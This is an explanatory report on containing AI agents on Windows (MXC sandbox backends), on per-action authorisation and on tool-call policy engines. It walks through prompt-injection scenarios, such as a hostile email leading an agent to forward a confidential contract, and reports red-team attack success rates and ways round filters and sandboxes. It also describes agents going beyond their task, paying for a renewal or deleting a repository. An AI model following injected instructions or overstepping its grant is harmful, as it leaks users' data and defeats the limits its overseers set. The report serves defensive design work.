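MXC calls each of its containment methods a backend. The default on Windows is process isolation, which turns the policy into an AppContainer, the Windows sandbox whose token must pass an additional check. Holmwood (2026), in *MXC Internals*, traced this conversion through the June source code:

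| Item in the policy | What MXC sets up in Windows |
|---|---|
| Name of the container | A package SID |
| Capabilities and network access | Capability SIDs |
| Readable and writable paths | File permissions, or an equivalent list of paths |
| Limits on the clipboard, display and input | Interface limits on the process |

MXC first registers an AppContainer profile under the container's name and receives a package SID. The same name produces the same SID on the next run, so Windows can recognise the container. MXC then adds the capabilities that the policy specifies, along with one named AgenticAppContainer that every container receives. It adds the internet capability only when the policy allows network access. A developer can also choose the stricter Less Privileged AppContainer.

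The interface limits go on a job object, which Windows uses to manage one or more processes as a unit. They can stop the program from reading the clipboard, switching desktops, shutting down the computer or sending keystrokes to other programs. The keystroke limit matters because Tom may have a terminal open that runs with his full token. If the contained program could type commands into that terminal, it could do anything Tom can. MXC can also block the program's calls to the part of the kernel that handles windows and graphics, which leaves the program less kernel code to attack.

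Then MXC creates the process in a suspended state. It gives the process a fresh set of environment variables (named settings), because those a program normally inherits from the one that started it often include passwords for web services. It attaches the job object before letting the process run, so the restrictions apply from the first instruction.

Suppose the generated code now tries to write to server.conf. Tom's SID is still in the token, and his permissions allow the request. The package SID has permission only to read, so the AppContainer check fails and Windows refuses the write. Tom gets the same result as with his restricted token, but without writing a launcher or inventing a SID.

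### Three ways to enforce the file rules

The June code had three methods of enforcing a policy's file rules under process isolation, which Holmwood calls tiers. MXC used the strongest one the machine supported.

Its first choice was BaseContainer, a new Windows function that takes the whole policy in one call. Windows itself then builds the token and applies the interface limits and file permissions. The function's name still began with "Experimental" in June.

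The second tier used an AppContainer with the Brokered File System, a Windows component that controls the program's access to files and keeps its own list of permitted paths. This did not change the DACLs on Tom's files, so MXC only had to undo the list. Microsoft's standard build of MXC did not include this tier, so it went straight to the third if BaseContainer was missing.

The third tier, which Holmwood describes as blunt, added entries for the package SID to the DACLs of the files and folders in the policy. MXC had to remove these entries afterwards, so it recorded each one and checked for leftovers the next time it started. If the computer lost power during a run, the extra permissions would stay on Tom's files until MXC next started. Because a container's name always gives the same package SID, a later container with that name could use those permissions.

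MXC running under Tom's ordinary token could not add the read entry, because Administrators own server.conf. An administrator would have to add it. Tom would probably not have this problem in a folder he owns.

When software chooses automatically between stronger and weaker methods, attackers can try to force it to use the weaker one. To block one way of doing this, the June code found the file broker's configuration program through a fixed system location, so an attacker could not make the program appear to be missing by changing environment variables.

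Microsoft published documentation for the BaseContainer function in late May 2026. Holmwood took this as a strong sign that the function, rather than the manual assembly of AppContainers, would become generally available. Version 1.0 may therefore not keep all three tiers.

### A separate user for each run

MXC can also use session isolation, which resembles the agent workspace. In the June code, MXC had Windows create a new user account, shared the folders in the policy with that account, started a session and ran the program there. Afterwards it stopped the session and removed the account.

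The program then has a token for a different user. By default it cannot read Tom's profile, his personal section of the registry (the Windows settings database) or the secrets that Windows encrypts for him. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) recommends session isolation for agents that run many long processes or need their own desktop, although the first release was to support only sessions without an interactive desktop. A separate session also keeps the agent away from the user's clipboard and input devices, which makes it harder for the agent to imitate a window on the user's screen or inject keystrokes.

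It was less clear how much the new account could do elsewhere on the machine. MXC relied on a Windows component to set the account's token, and Microsoft had not released that component when Holmwood examined the code. The account might therefore have been an ordinary local user or something more restricted.

Sharing folders with the account was also risky because Windows applied each grant to everything below the shared folder. A developer who shared `C:\` would have opened the whole drive to the agent. Microsoft calls the result of such a grant "catastrophic" in a code comment. As an emergency measure, MXC silently dropped requests for drive roots, the Windows directory, Program Files and a few similar locations.

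The filter compared only the text of paths, so it matched `C:\Program Files` but not the same folder under its old short name, `PROGRA~1`, or through a link from another location. An agent could not exploit this directly because it did not write the policy. A developer who let the model propose which folders to share would have removed that protection.

### Is MXC a security boundary?

In June, Microsoft warned in the source code's README that "no MXC profiles should be treated as security boundaries currently". It knew that the development kit sometimes generated policies that were too permissive, and it intended to fix this before general availability. Microsoft also listed denied paths and the blocking or filtering of outbound connections as not yet supported on Windows, although Holmwood found code for firewall rules tied to a container's package SID.

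One of MXC's network controls depended on the contained program's cooperation. MXC could use environment variables to direct the program's web traffic through a proxy, an intermediary that filters connections. A program could bypass the proxy by opening its own network connection, and a hostile program would be the most likely to do so. The control therefore falls short of Anderson's requirement that a reference monitor check every reference.

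By October Microsoft was more confident. It wrote in *Microsoft Execution Containers* that the containment is designed to prevent a forbidden change to the server configuration whatever the model, generated code, plugin or tool does. This statement of purpose does not commit Microsoft to treating every escape as a vulnerability, a commitment it had made for the agent workspace. CodeReport Global cautions against taking general availability as a security certification and advises readers to test the exact version of Windows and the backend they plan to use. Microsoft supports process isolation on Windows 11 24H2 and later.

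The strength of the isolation also depends on the backend. Under process isolation, the agent's code shares a kernel with everything else on the machine, including third-party drivers, so a flaw in that kernel could let the code escape. A micro-VM runs the code on a separate system, in a very small virtual machine behind a hypervisor, the layer that divides one physical computer into several virtual ones. Microsoft recommends micro-VMs for higher-risk work, such as running untrusted external code, and cites research showing that language models are developing the ability to escape from sandboxes. The micro-VM backends were still experimental when version 1.0 came out.

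### Telling the agent from the user

If an agent has its own account, Windows can record its actions under its own SID. Process isolation separates the agent from Tom less clearly, because Tom's SID stays in the token. An agent that runs outside any container has only Tom's identity.

Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* proposes tags for a coding agent that runs in the user's own session: "Agent-driven processes and tokens can be tagged for attribution." Microsoft Entra, the company's identity service for organisations, would use the distinction between people and agents when controlling access. Microsoft describes the tags in the present tense but writes that Entra "will help" to distinguish agents' actions from people's. In October it announced that Windows would support this "soon".

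An attribution tag does less than a package SID. An administrator could use it to see that an agent deleted a file, but it would not prevent the deletion unless some part of the system checked the tag first. The AgenticAppContainer capability could already serve as a partial marker, since the June code gave it to every process-isolation container built as an AppContainer, but it would not identify agents that run without MXC.

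Nair (2026), in *MXC Containment Policies To Control AI Agent Permissions And Access*, gives an example of why an identity service needs to distinguish an AI agent's requests from a user's. Suppose a company's Conditional Access rules, which set the conditions for reaching its online services, stop Maria from opening her work email on a laptop that does not meet company standards. She might ask an AI agent to fetch the messages, and the agent might succeed. To prevent this, the service has to identify the request as coming from an agent and apply a suitable rule.

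Nair also describes new controls in Intune, Microsoft's service for managing company computers. An administrator can create a containment policy for all known agents that support MXC, or only for particular ones, and set folders to deny, read-only or read-write. The policy also determines whether an agent may use an MXC container. The policy cannot contain an agent whose developer has not adopted MXC, so companies have to restrict such agents with their other compliance and security controls.

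The available information gives this picture of what people can use:

| Feature | Latest reported status |
|---|---|
| Agent accounts and workspace | Preview for Windows Insiders, December 2025 |
| MXC process isolation | Generally available, October 2026 |
| MXC session isolation | Among the backends Microsoft listed in October 2026 |
| MXC micro-VMs | Experimental, October 2026 |
| Intune containment policies | Private preview for process isolation only, November 2026 |
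| Separating agent and user activity in Entra | Announced in October 2026 as coming soon |
| Managing MXC containers through Agent 365 | Announced in October 2026 as coming soon |

Agent 365 is Microsoft's service for monitoring and governing an organisation's agents. In its June announcement, Microsoft described the service as integrated with MXC, but in October it still listed control over containers on users' own machines as a future feature. The October statement is probably more reliable because it is more recent.

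### The same check with a different token

These features control an agent's access mostly through mechanisms that Windows had before AI agents, including user accounts, sessions, AppContainers, job objects and DACLs. The SRM's access check and the handles that result from it are unchanged. Microsoft has mainly added software that prepares better inputs for this check: a separate user, a narrower token, or permissions that last only for one run. The main exception is the Brokered File System, which keeps its list of permitted paths outside the DACLs.

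These limits apply whether or not a model chose the action, which is useful for containment. Holmwood notes that MXC would treat a third-party plugin or a script that a user pasted in exactly as it treats an agent's code. The same design means that Windows receives no description of the task. Tom may have asked the agent only to repair one broken link, but his policy lets it rewrite every page in the website folder.

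The policy is less precise than a DACL, which can grant the right to edit without the right to delete. Tom's original entries let the agent read and change existing pages but did not include the right to delete them. In the June code's third tier, a read-write path granted reading, writing, executing and deleting together. Intune's three folder settings do not separate editing from deleting either.

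Suppose an attacker injects an instruction for the agent to copy server.conf into a new page in the website folder. The policy allows the agent to read the configuration and write in the folder, so Windows permits both steps. The web server then publishes the page, including any passwords in the configuration. Blocking the agent's network access would not prevent this, because the agent doesn't need to open a connection.

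Windows has even less control over what happens on other computers. If Tom gives the agent network access and an OAuth token for GitHub, a container can restrict which servers the agent's code contacts. But, as CodeReport Global explains, it cannot control whether that GitHub identity may change a remote resource. Once the connection is open, the container will not stop the agent from deleting a repository, even if Tom only wanted it to read a bug report.

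## Why is a correct token not enough when a model chooses the actions?

An agent with a correct access token and a genuine OAuth token can still delete a repository that Tom only wanted it to read. Both tokens show that the agent works for Tom, but neither records what he asked it to do.

An agent needs a check at every step, and NT already checks every request to open a resource, so a process that opens 500 files goes through 500 checks. But the authority behind those checks stays largely fixed, because Windows normally uses the same token for the last file as for the first.

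Each check depends only on the token, the security descriptor and the requested rights, not on Tom's instructions or anything the program did earlier. Two requests with the same inputs get the same answer, even if one is part of the job and the other would leak a trade secret. Better permissions would not help, because any change would affect both requests equally.

This is per-process authorisation, in which the identity and rights attached to a process determine what the running program may access. In per-action authorisation, the decision on each proposed action depends on identity and also on the action's arguments, the task and possibly the history.

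| | Per-process authorisation | Per-action authorisation |
|---|---|---|
| Information used | The process's identity and rights, and the permissions on the resource | The same, plus the action's arguments, the task and possibly earlier actions |
| Same request for a different purpose | Same answer | Answer can differ |
| What somebody has to specify | Who may use which resource | Also what each task requires |
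| If the model chooses badly | Anything the token permits can happen | Only actions that pass the task's rules can happen |

### Why ordinary programs could manage without more

Maria's spreadsheet program runs with her token, so Windows would let it open all her contracts and send them to a competitor. The program does not do this, because nobody wrote the code for it. Its code is an unofficial second limit. The program can perform only the actions in *A* ∩ *B*, where *A* is the set that the token permits and *B* is the set that the code can produce, which is small for a spreadsheet program.

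This second limit was never completely reliable. A dishonest programmer can hide harmful code in a useful program, and an attacker can exploit a bug to run their own code, which is why Chromium tightly confines its renderer. Still, most programs usually do only what their programmers intended, and Windows users have long relied on that.

An agent with general tools, such as a command shell, can produce almost any action, so *B* hardly limits it and *A* ∩ *B* is close to the whole of *A*. The text the agent reads influences which of those actions it takes. An attacker who can supply some of that text doesn't need to exploit a bug, because the agent normally works by reading text and acting on it.

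An agent can also go beyond its task without any attacker. OpenAI's guide *Agent security in the enterprise* (August 2026) compares how an employee, conventional software and an agent handle the same invoices. During the work, a subscription to a document-signing service turns out to be about to lapse. The employee recognises the renewal as a new commitment and refers it to someone else. The software stops because renewals fall outside its rules. The agent may infer that renewing the subscription would keep the invoices moving, and try to pay. The vendor and the amount may be permitted, but nobody has authorised the agent to sign a contract.

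### What the task needs

Let *T* be the set of actions that the task needs. If an action is in *T* but not in *A*, the system refuses necessary work. The agent has no reason to take the actions that are in *A* but not in *T*, written *A* \ *T*. It could still take any of them if the model makes a mistake or someone influences the model.

Suppose Maria tells an agent to go through her unread mail and answer any supplier who is waiting for a payment date. Her mailbox holds 2,000 messages; 12 are unread, and three of those are from waiting suppliers. *T* consists of reading the 12 messages, looking up three dates and sending three short replies. If the agent has ordinary access to her mail, *A* includes reading all 2,000 messages and sending anything to any address. The exposed part therefore includes reading the other 1,988 messages, emailing anyone besides the three suppliers, and sending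 those suppliers replies with the wrong attachments.

Nobody could have written down *T* when Maria's account was set up, because it depends on what she asks for. Errico (2026), in *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)*, gives the example of an agent deleting database records, which looks dangerous in isolation but is what the user wants after asking the agent to "clean up my test data". The deletion is in *T* for that request, but not for every request.

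*T* can also change after the work has started. Maria did not know which suppliers were waiting, so the agent has to read her mail to find out. One supplier might ask for the date to go to a colleague in accounts, and emailing that colleague then probably belongs in *T* too. Messages from outsiders therefore legitimately help determine what the task needs. The agent could not do the job if the system ignored everything in them, but accepting everything would let an attacker add actions to *T* by sending an email.

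In practice *A* tends to grow, because people complain when a system refuses necessary work but rarely notice unused permissions. People who write access policies may grant too much just to avoid support requests, as Silverlock notes in *The Agent Access Model*, a paper that the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare published in August 2026.

### The confused deputy

Long before language models, programmers knew that someone could misuse a program's authority by giving the program the right text. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes the standard example, which concerns Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

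Tymshare kept a compiler in a system directory called SYSX. The compiler collected statistics about its use in a file there named STAT, so the operators gave it a "home files license", which let it write to any file in SYSX. Users could also name a file for the compiler's debugging output. The company's billing records were in SYSX too, in a file named BILL, and one day a user gave that name for the debugging output. When the compiler tried to open BILL for writing, the operating system allowed it because the compiler had the necessary licence, and the compiler overwrote the billing records.

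The compiler could write to BILL even when the user running it had no right to. Hardy traced the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority, the user who ran it and the licence from the operators. It needed the user's authority to write the debugging file and the licence to write the statistics, but could not specify which one it was using. The code that wrote the debugging output had been correct until the operators added the licence.

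Tymshare first added a system call that let a program choose between its two authorities. If the compiler used the user's authority to open BILL, the request would fail. A Windows thread can do something similar by impersonating another user. But Tymshare soon had applications that needed more than two authorities, some of which had nothing to do with files. Hardy concluded that the better solution was a capability, a reference that both identifies a resource and gives its holder the right to use it. (An AppContainer capability SID is something different, despite the name.) The user would pass the compiler a capability for the debugging file instead of a name, and a user without a capability for BILL couldn't pass one.

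*The Confused Deputy*, a set of lecture slides from UT Austin, shows how to do this with ordinary operating system features. A launcher with limited authority opens the debugging file and passes the open file to the compiler. On Windows, the launcher would pass a duplicated handle.

Prompt injection follows the same pattern. The sender of a hostile email has no right to read Maria's mailbox, but her agent does, and the sender's text leads the agent to use that right for the sender's benefit. The compiler used the wrong one of its two authorities, and its programmers could in principle have fixed this by finding every line that opened a file and specifying the right one. Maria's agent is harder to fix because it has only her authority but receives instructions from several people. All their text goes into the same model, which produces a single tool call with no reliable mark of whose words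 caused it. It would be sensible to require the agent to act on a stranger's instructions only with the stranger's authority, but the software would need a way to detect when that rule applies.

Capabilities therefore help an agent less than they helped the compiler. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026) recommends them for agents, and they do keep an agent from using a resource it wasn't given. But if the agent's job requires capabilities to read and send mail, the model can still combine them in the wrong way. In *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*, Rajani, Garg and Rezk proved that access control and capabilities are fundamentally different. They also related freedom from confused-deputy attacks to information-flow integrity, which concerns whether untrusted data can influence trusted results. Defences that track data through an agent's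 work use this idea.

### A mailbox in which every check passes

Suppose one of Maria's 12 unread messages comes from an attacker and contains a hidden instruction for the agent to find the contract with her largest customer and forward it to an outside address. The agent follows the instruction. It runs in an AppContainer, uses a local copy of the mailbox and sends messages through an online mail service.

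| Step | What the system checks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The agent opens the mailbox file | Whether its token has the right to read the file | Granted |
| It connects to the mail service | Whether its token has the internet capability | Allowed |
| It submits a message | Whether its OAuth token permits sending from Maria's account | Accepted |
| The service delivers the message | Whether the account may write to outside addresses | Delivered |

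Every check is correct, in that Maria did give the agent access to her mailbox and permission to send from her account. The SRM doesn't detect that the agent has read the contract, because the mailbox is one file and the right to read it covers all 2,000 messages.

Suppose that on another day Maria asks the agent to forward the same contract to her lawyer. The agent opens the same file with the same rights, connects to the same service and presents the same OAuth token. An access check that blocked the theft would also block this request. To tell the two cases apart, the system needs more information, such as the recipient's address and what Maria asked for.

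Errico calls the general problem compositional risk. An agent is allowed to read a confidential file and to send email, but doing one after the other can amount to a breach. According to Errico, existing policy systems check whether an action is permitted, but not whether it makes sense given the user's request and what the agent has already done.

### How often injected instructions succeed

This matters mainly because models don't reliably ignore instructions in the material they read. Models have improved a great deal, but attackers still succeed, and their success rate depends heavily on how hard they try.

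The security company Gray Swan invited the public to attack agents that called tools, wrote code or operated a computer's graphical interface. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports that 464 people made 272,000 attempts on 13 models in 41 scenarios, and that 8,648 attempts, about 3%, succeeded. Every model was breached at least once, with success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

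Those models are now old. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, from September, gives newer results:

| Test of Fable 5.1 | Design | Success without injection safeguards | Success with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan benchmark | 37 scenarios, 1,804 attacks chosen because they worked on many models | 0.1% on the first try, 1.0% within 15 tries | Not part of the test |
| Coding | 40 scenarios, 200 attempts each by an attacking system trained on those scenarios | 56.87% of attempts | 12.80% of attempts |
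| Computer use | 14 scenarios, 200 attempts each by a similar attacking system | 0.07% of attempts | 0.07% of attempts |
| Browser use | 110 scenarios, 10 attempts each with attacks developed against an older model | 2.64% of attempts | 0% |

On the Gray Swan benchmark, the best model from another company was Gemini 3.7 Flash, which attackers misled within 15 tries 9.2% of the time. For most others, the rate was between 24% and 53%. These rates are much higher than those from the public competition, partly because the competition counted single attempts.

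In the coding test, when one of Anthropic's filters for dangerous cybersecurity requests blocked Fable 5.1, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead. This happened to about 64% of the requests, and every successful attack came through the older model. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. The newest model was therefore robust in this test, but the product people use includes the older model, and with the safeguards on, the attacker succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios.

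Anthropic considers this test much harsher than real conditions because a real attacker does not usually know the exact task or get 200 attempts at it. That seems fair for a targeted attack on one company, but Anthropic notes in the same document that an attacker can send one email to a thousand inboxes and reach every agent that summarises it. If each copy had an independent 0.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 63% (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰).

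These are also not the latest figures for the strongest models. Anthropic released a successor in November, described in *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Newer models are still vulnerable, though. *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of long office tasks by PromptArmor, a company that studies AI security threats, reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

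### The case for a narrow token for each task

The expected harm from prompt injection depends on how often attacks succeed and how much damage a successful one can do. Training and filters make success less frequent, while *A* limits the damage. OpenAI's guide uses "effective blast radius" for the harm that is still possible with all enforced controls in place. A tight boundary around the process reduces that harm whatever the model does, even if nobody recognises the attack.

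That is a strong argument for keeping per-process authorisation and making the token much narrower. Suppose a launcher copies Maria's 12 unread messages and the payment schedule into a new folder. It starts the agent's tools in a container that can read only that folder, write only to a drafts folder and make no network connections. Maria then reads the drafts and sends them herself. Even if the attacker's message completely persuades the model, it achieves very little, because the contract is not in the folder and the agent has no means of sending it. *A* is now close to *T*, so checking each action as well would catch little more.

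This approach is also simple, because the rules concern files and network connections, which Windows can already control, and a person can read the whole policy in a minute. By Anderson's standard, that is an advantage over a system that has to interpret Maria's request and judge each email against it. A narrow token is probably enough for many routine tasks, and anyone designing a more elaborate check should first ask whether the agent needs so much access.

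Copying only the data a task needs works less well when nobody can list that data in advance. If Maria asks the agent to resolve a dispute with a supplier, any message from the past five years might be relevant. Either the launcher copies a large part of the mailbox, or the agent keeps stopping to ask for more messages.

Even a correct token may be too broad, because it can grant only the permissions that the system defines. A mail service might have a permission for sending mail but none limited to sending a payment date to three particular suppliers. The smallest set of permissions that covers *T* then still allows many actions outside it. The drafts folder avoids this by leaving the sending to Maria, but the agent could still copy a passage from one supplier's message into a draft to another, and she might not notice.

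Silverlock gives an example in which the dangerous action is part of the task. Every night, a finance team's agent fetches a report from a payment processor, compares it with two ledgers and posts a summary. For certain exceptions, it may also open a support case with the processor. A memo in one of the ledgers contains an instruction to attach the full account history to such a case. A narrow token would have allowed the agent to open the case, because the original grant included that action. Silverlock's design refuses the action because the agent has by then read protected data, which removes its permission to contact the processor.

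### Cloudflare and OpenAI on what to add

Cloudflare and OpenAI published overlapping advice on this problem in August 2026. Both say that a valid credential does not determine which actions an agent may take. They recommend short-lived credentials for each task, limits on network access, and enforcement outside the model, because forbidding an action in a prompt does not prevent it. Neither company tested its recommendations experimentally, and both sell products in this area.

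Silverlock and OpenAI differ on how many actions need a decision. Silverlock's central rule is to "authorize every action against the task and its accumulated state", and to refuse anything the task's policy does not name. Its first step, though, is to reduce what the agent can do, so that there is less to judge. OpenAI concentrates on consequential actions, such as payments, changes to live systems and messages to outsiders, and wants controls as close as possible to the effect they limit. For instance, a payment system should enforce its own threshold. Maria's agent would face fewer checks under OpenAI's approach, but somebody would have to classify its actions correctly. They could wrongly classify reading a contract as harmless because it changes nothing. OpenAI warns that approval before sending does not undo a sensitive read or close other routes by which the data could leave.

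The companies also differ in how cautiously they treat the user's intent. Silverlock accepts inferring intent to help assess risk, but points out that an attacker can shape the inference through the same text that misleads the agent. This is a serious problem for proposals like Errico's, which would compare each action with the user's apparent purpose, although Errico would also always block a certain class of actions. OpenAI would let a second model review doubtful actions and recommend escalation, but never as the only protection against an effect that must not happen automatically.

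Cloudflare and OpenAI disagree most clearly about tasks that outgrow their original scope. Under Cloudflare's approach, the system sets a ceiling on *A* when the task begins, and the agent's permissions can only shrink from then on. A person can approve a risky action below the ceiling but cannot raise the ceiling, so broader access requires a new task in a fresh, isolated environment. OpenAI recommends pausing the task and asking for a decision, preferably one that grants the extra access for a limited time.

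If the supplier wants the payment date sent to a colleague whose address was not in the original grant, Cloudflare's rule would make Maria start again, which is a nuisance for one email. The rule suits the nightly finance job much better, because a company can define that task once and reuse the definition. Under OpenAI's rule, Maria could approve the address and let the agent continue, but the model would still have the same messages in front of it. If the attacker's message was among them, it could influence what the agent asked her to approve next.

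## How can each tool call be checked before it runs?

Most of the harm an attacker can do through an agent requires a tool call, which software outside the model can check before running it.

Suppose Maria's company sells office chairs and uses an agent to answer customers. The agent may issue refunds, but only up to $500 and only to the card that the customer paid with. A customer writes that a chair arrived broken, and the model proposes this call:

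```
tool:       process_refund
arguments:  orderId = 12345
            amount = 450
            destination = original_card
```

The program that runs the agent parses this text into a tool name and arguments that software can compare. It can immediately reject a malformed call, such as one in which the amount is a word. It then adds the identity of the agent or its user, which it takes from an OAuth token and not from the model's output, so the model can't gain authority by writing a different name. A policy engine checks the call and the identity against a set of rules. If the rules allow the call, the program runs the tool. If they forbid it, the model usually receives an error message and can try something else. Some systems can also hold the call until a person decides.

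Many agents have no such check. They often find and call their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard that, according to Microsoft, has no built-in step for checking a call against a policy before it runs. An ordinary Windows program can't open a protected file without the SRM's check, but an agent's developer has to add the check and make sure that every tool call goes through it.

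The inputs compare with NT's as follows:

| Input | NT access check | Tool-call check |
|---|---|---|
| Who is acting | SIDs in the access token | Identity from an OAuth token |
| Kind of action | Bits in the access mask | Name of the tool |
| Target | The resource being opened | The tool, plus any target named in the arguments |
| Details of the action | None | Arguments, such as an amount or a recipient |
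| Purpose | None | The task, if the system supplies it |
| Rules | DACL attached to the resource | Policy that usually covers many tools |
| Result | Grant or refuse | Run, refuse or ask a person |

Compared with the Windows check, a check on a tool call mainly adds the call's arguments. When a Windows process asks to write to a file, its request doesn't include what it will write, whereas a refund call states the amount. The agent's task is harder to supply to the check. Either somebody has to turn the task into rules beforehand, or the check has to include a model that reads a description of it.

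The result of each check also lasts for less time than a Windows handle. If Maria's company lowers the refund limit to $200 at noon, a check on every call applies the new limit to the next refund. Checking every call is closer than using a handle to what Saltzer and Schroeder meant by complete mediation.

### The refund rule in both forms

Windows lets a program define its own type of protected resource and assign bits in the access mask to particular operations. If the refund service did this, with 0x1 as the right to issue a refund, the agent's ACL entry would be:

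```
Allow  S-1-5-21-1000-2000-3000-6001 (refund agent)   0x1
```

This entry allows refunds of any amount to any card, because Windows receives neither the amount nor the card. The service could instead define 0x1 as "refund up to $500 to the original card" and 0x2 as "any other refund", then examine each call and have Windows check the matching bit. But then the service would be interpreting the arguments. A mask also has only 16 bits for rights that a service defines, so a company with many limits would soon run out.

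AgentCore, a service from Amazon Web Services (AWS) for running agents, can test the arguments directly. Its rules can use Cedar, a language for access policies. The rule below adapts an example from AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, with a shorter name for the gateway and an added condition for the card:

```
permit(
    principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
    action == AgentCore::Action::"RefundTool__process_refund",
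    resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"refund-gateway"
) when {
    principal.hasTag("username") &&
    principal.getTag("username") == "refund-agent" &&
    context.input.amount <= 500 &&
    context.input.destination == "original_card"
};
```

The username corresponds to the SID in the ACL entry and the action to the mask, but the last two conditions have no counterpart there. AWS explains that the gateway between the agent and its tools copies the call's arguments into the "context" part of the request. The $450 refund satisfies both conditions, so it is allowed.

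Small mistakes in such a rule change what it allows. AWS says its original example allows refunds of $500 or less, but the code requires an amount below 500, so it would refuse a refund of exactly $500. If the refund tool counted in cents, the same code would refuse anything above $4.99.

The rule also assumes that the refund tool sends the money to the destination given in its arguments. If a free-text note could override that destination, a call could pass the check and still send the money to another card. A safer tool would have no destination argument and would always look up the card on the order. The agent could not then request the forbidden payment, and the company would have one fewer rule to maintain.

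### Rules for a particular task

The $500 limit applies to every refund, but many restrictions make sense only for one task. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a policy language for both kinds of restriction. Each rule names a tool, allows or forbids calls to it, and can set conditions on the arguments. The conditions can compare numbers, check whether a value is in a list or match text against a pattern.

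In their main example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in a certain email. The list says to summarise the user's recent emails and post the summary to the user's account on Slack, a workplace messaging service. Once the agent has read the list and looked up the account, the policy looks roughly like this:

```
allow search_emails    when sender == "alice" and
                            subject == "TODOs for the week"
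allow get_slack_info
allow read_emails      when recent == 20
allow send_slack_msg   when to == "alice"
```

One of the 20 emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider, and the model proposes a call to `send_email`. No rule mentions that tool, so Progent blocks the call and tells the agent to continue by other means. The agent then posts the summary as the user wanted.

For each call, Progent selects the rules for that tool and tests the forbid rules before the allow rules. The call can run only if no forbid rule matches it and at least one allow rule does. Progent sorts the rules itself, so their order in the file doesn't matter, unlike the order of entries in a DACL.

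When Progent blocks a call, it can return an error message, stop the agent or ask the user. The experiments used error messages, which let the agent carry on with the legitimate part of the task.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates banking, Slack, travel and office tasks with hostile instructions hidden in the tools' output. They also used the Agent Security Bench, which has ten other scenarios. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, wrote each task's policy from the user's request and revised it as the agent worked.

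| Benchmark and agent model | Attack success without Progent | Attack success with Progent |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 39.9% | 1.0% |
| AgentDojo, Claude Sonnet 4 | 6.8% | 0.5% |
| AgentDojo, Meta-SecAlign-70B | 4.8% | 0.3% |
| Agent Security Bench, GPT-4o | 70.3% | 3.9% |

The agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as before, though some models completed slightly fewer. Shi and colleagues don't report the added delay. Comparing a call with a few rules should be quick, but having a model write and revise the rules probably takes much longer.

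The results support checking arguments as well as tool names. A simpler defence used a model to choose the tools a task needed and removed the others. It let more attacks through than Progent, and the agent completed fewer legitimate tasks. Allowing or removing whole tools is often too coarse, because an agent that has to email one person needs the email tool, and an attacker can use the same tool.

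Progent can't stop an attack that uses only the permissions the task requires. Shi and colleagues left out two AgentDojo attacks that persuade a travel agent to recommend a different, genuine hotel, because no permission distinguishes that recommendation from a good one. On the Agent Security Bench, the generated policies failed mostly on hostile tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of tools the task needed. Policies written by people who knew which tools to trust reduced attack success on that benchmark to zero.

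### Attributes and warning signs

*AgentGuard* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses attribute-based access control, in which a rule refers to properties of the agent and the call. Maria's company could write one rule allowing any agent with the role "customer support" to refund up to $500, instead of a separate rule for each agent. The conditional allow entries in Windows are a limited version of this idea.

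AgentGuard's rules can refer to an agent's identity, role and trust level, the tool and its arguments, the target address, and what has happened in the session. A developer adds about ten lines of code to the agent, which then sends each call to a separate control server and follows the server's decision. The server can therefore apply the same rules to agents on several machines. It can decide by rule or refer the call to a model or a person. Luo and colleagues report no experiment, so how well this works in practice is unknown.

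*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) puts more emphasis on recognising attacks. It describes a layer that modifies the libraries through which an agent communicates with its model. When the model proposes a tool call, the layer suspends the agent and sends the call to a gateway. The gateway extracts all the text from the arguments, including text nested up to 32 levels deep, and treats anything deeper as suspicious. It compares the text with 22 patterns, such as fragments of hostile database commands and the names of files that usually contain passwords, and then applies any rules the company has written. The gateway blocks calls that break a rule and holds other high-risk calls for up to five minutes while a person decides.

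Suppose a user asks for a summary of customer feedback, and an injected instruction makes the model propose a database query that also deletes the audit log. Aegis gives the arguments' content more weight than the tool's name, so the query looks dangerous even if the tool is called "run report".

Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a set that Yuan and colleagues assembled. It also wrongly blocked six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%), all database queries containing an "or" condition. The check added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, and 99% of checks took at most 23.1 milliseconds. The tests covered individual calls rather than whole tasks on a standard agent benchmark, so they don't show how often agents complete tasks with Aegis running. The perfect score is also limited evidence because both the attacks and the patterns came from known techniques, and Yuan and colleagues accept that Aegis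 may miss new variants.

A set of attack patterns is a list of prohibitions, the kind of policy that Saltzer and Schroeder advised against. A refund for the wrong order contains no suspicious text. To catch it, Maria's company would need a rule about refunds, and the engine would need a record of which order the customer had complained about.

### Engines in commercial use

AgentCore's gateway checks every call an agent makes through it. It refuses any call that no rule permits, and a forbid rule always overrides a permit rule. In log-only mode, it records what it would have decided but doesn't block any calls. AWS's *AGENTSEC02-BP01 Implement tool authorization* recommends using this mode before enforcing new rules, and having a person approve high-risk calls that change something, such as payments and outgoing email.

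The gateway can also hold the credentials for the tools behind it. An agent without its own credentials can't avoid the check by contacting the refund service directly, which is an advantage over a check inside the agent's program.

AWS has since extended Cedar into a language named Dogwood, which is compatible with existing Cedar rules. According to AWS's *Policy authoring guide*, a Dogwood rule can use a score that a separate safety filter computes during the check, such as an estimate of whether text is a prompt attack. This gives the engine more information, but the decision is then only as reliable as the filter.

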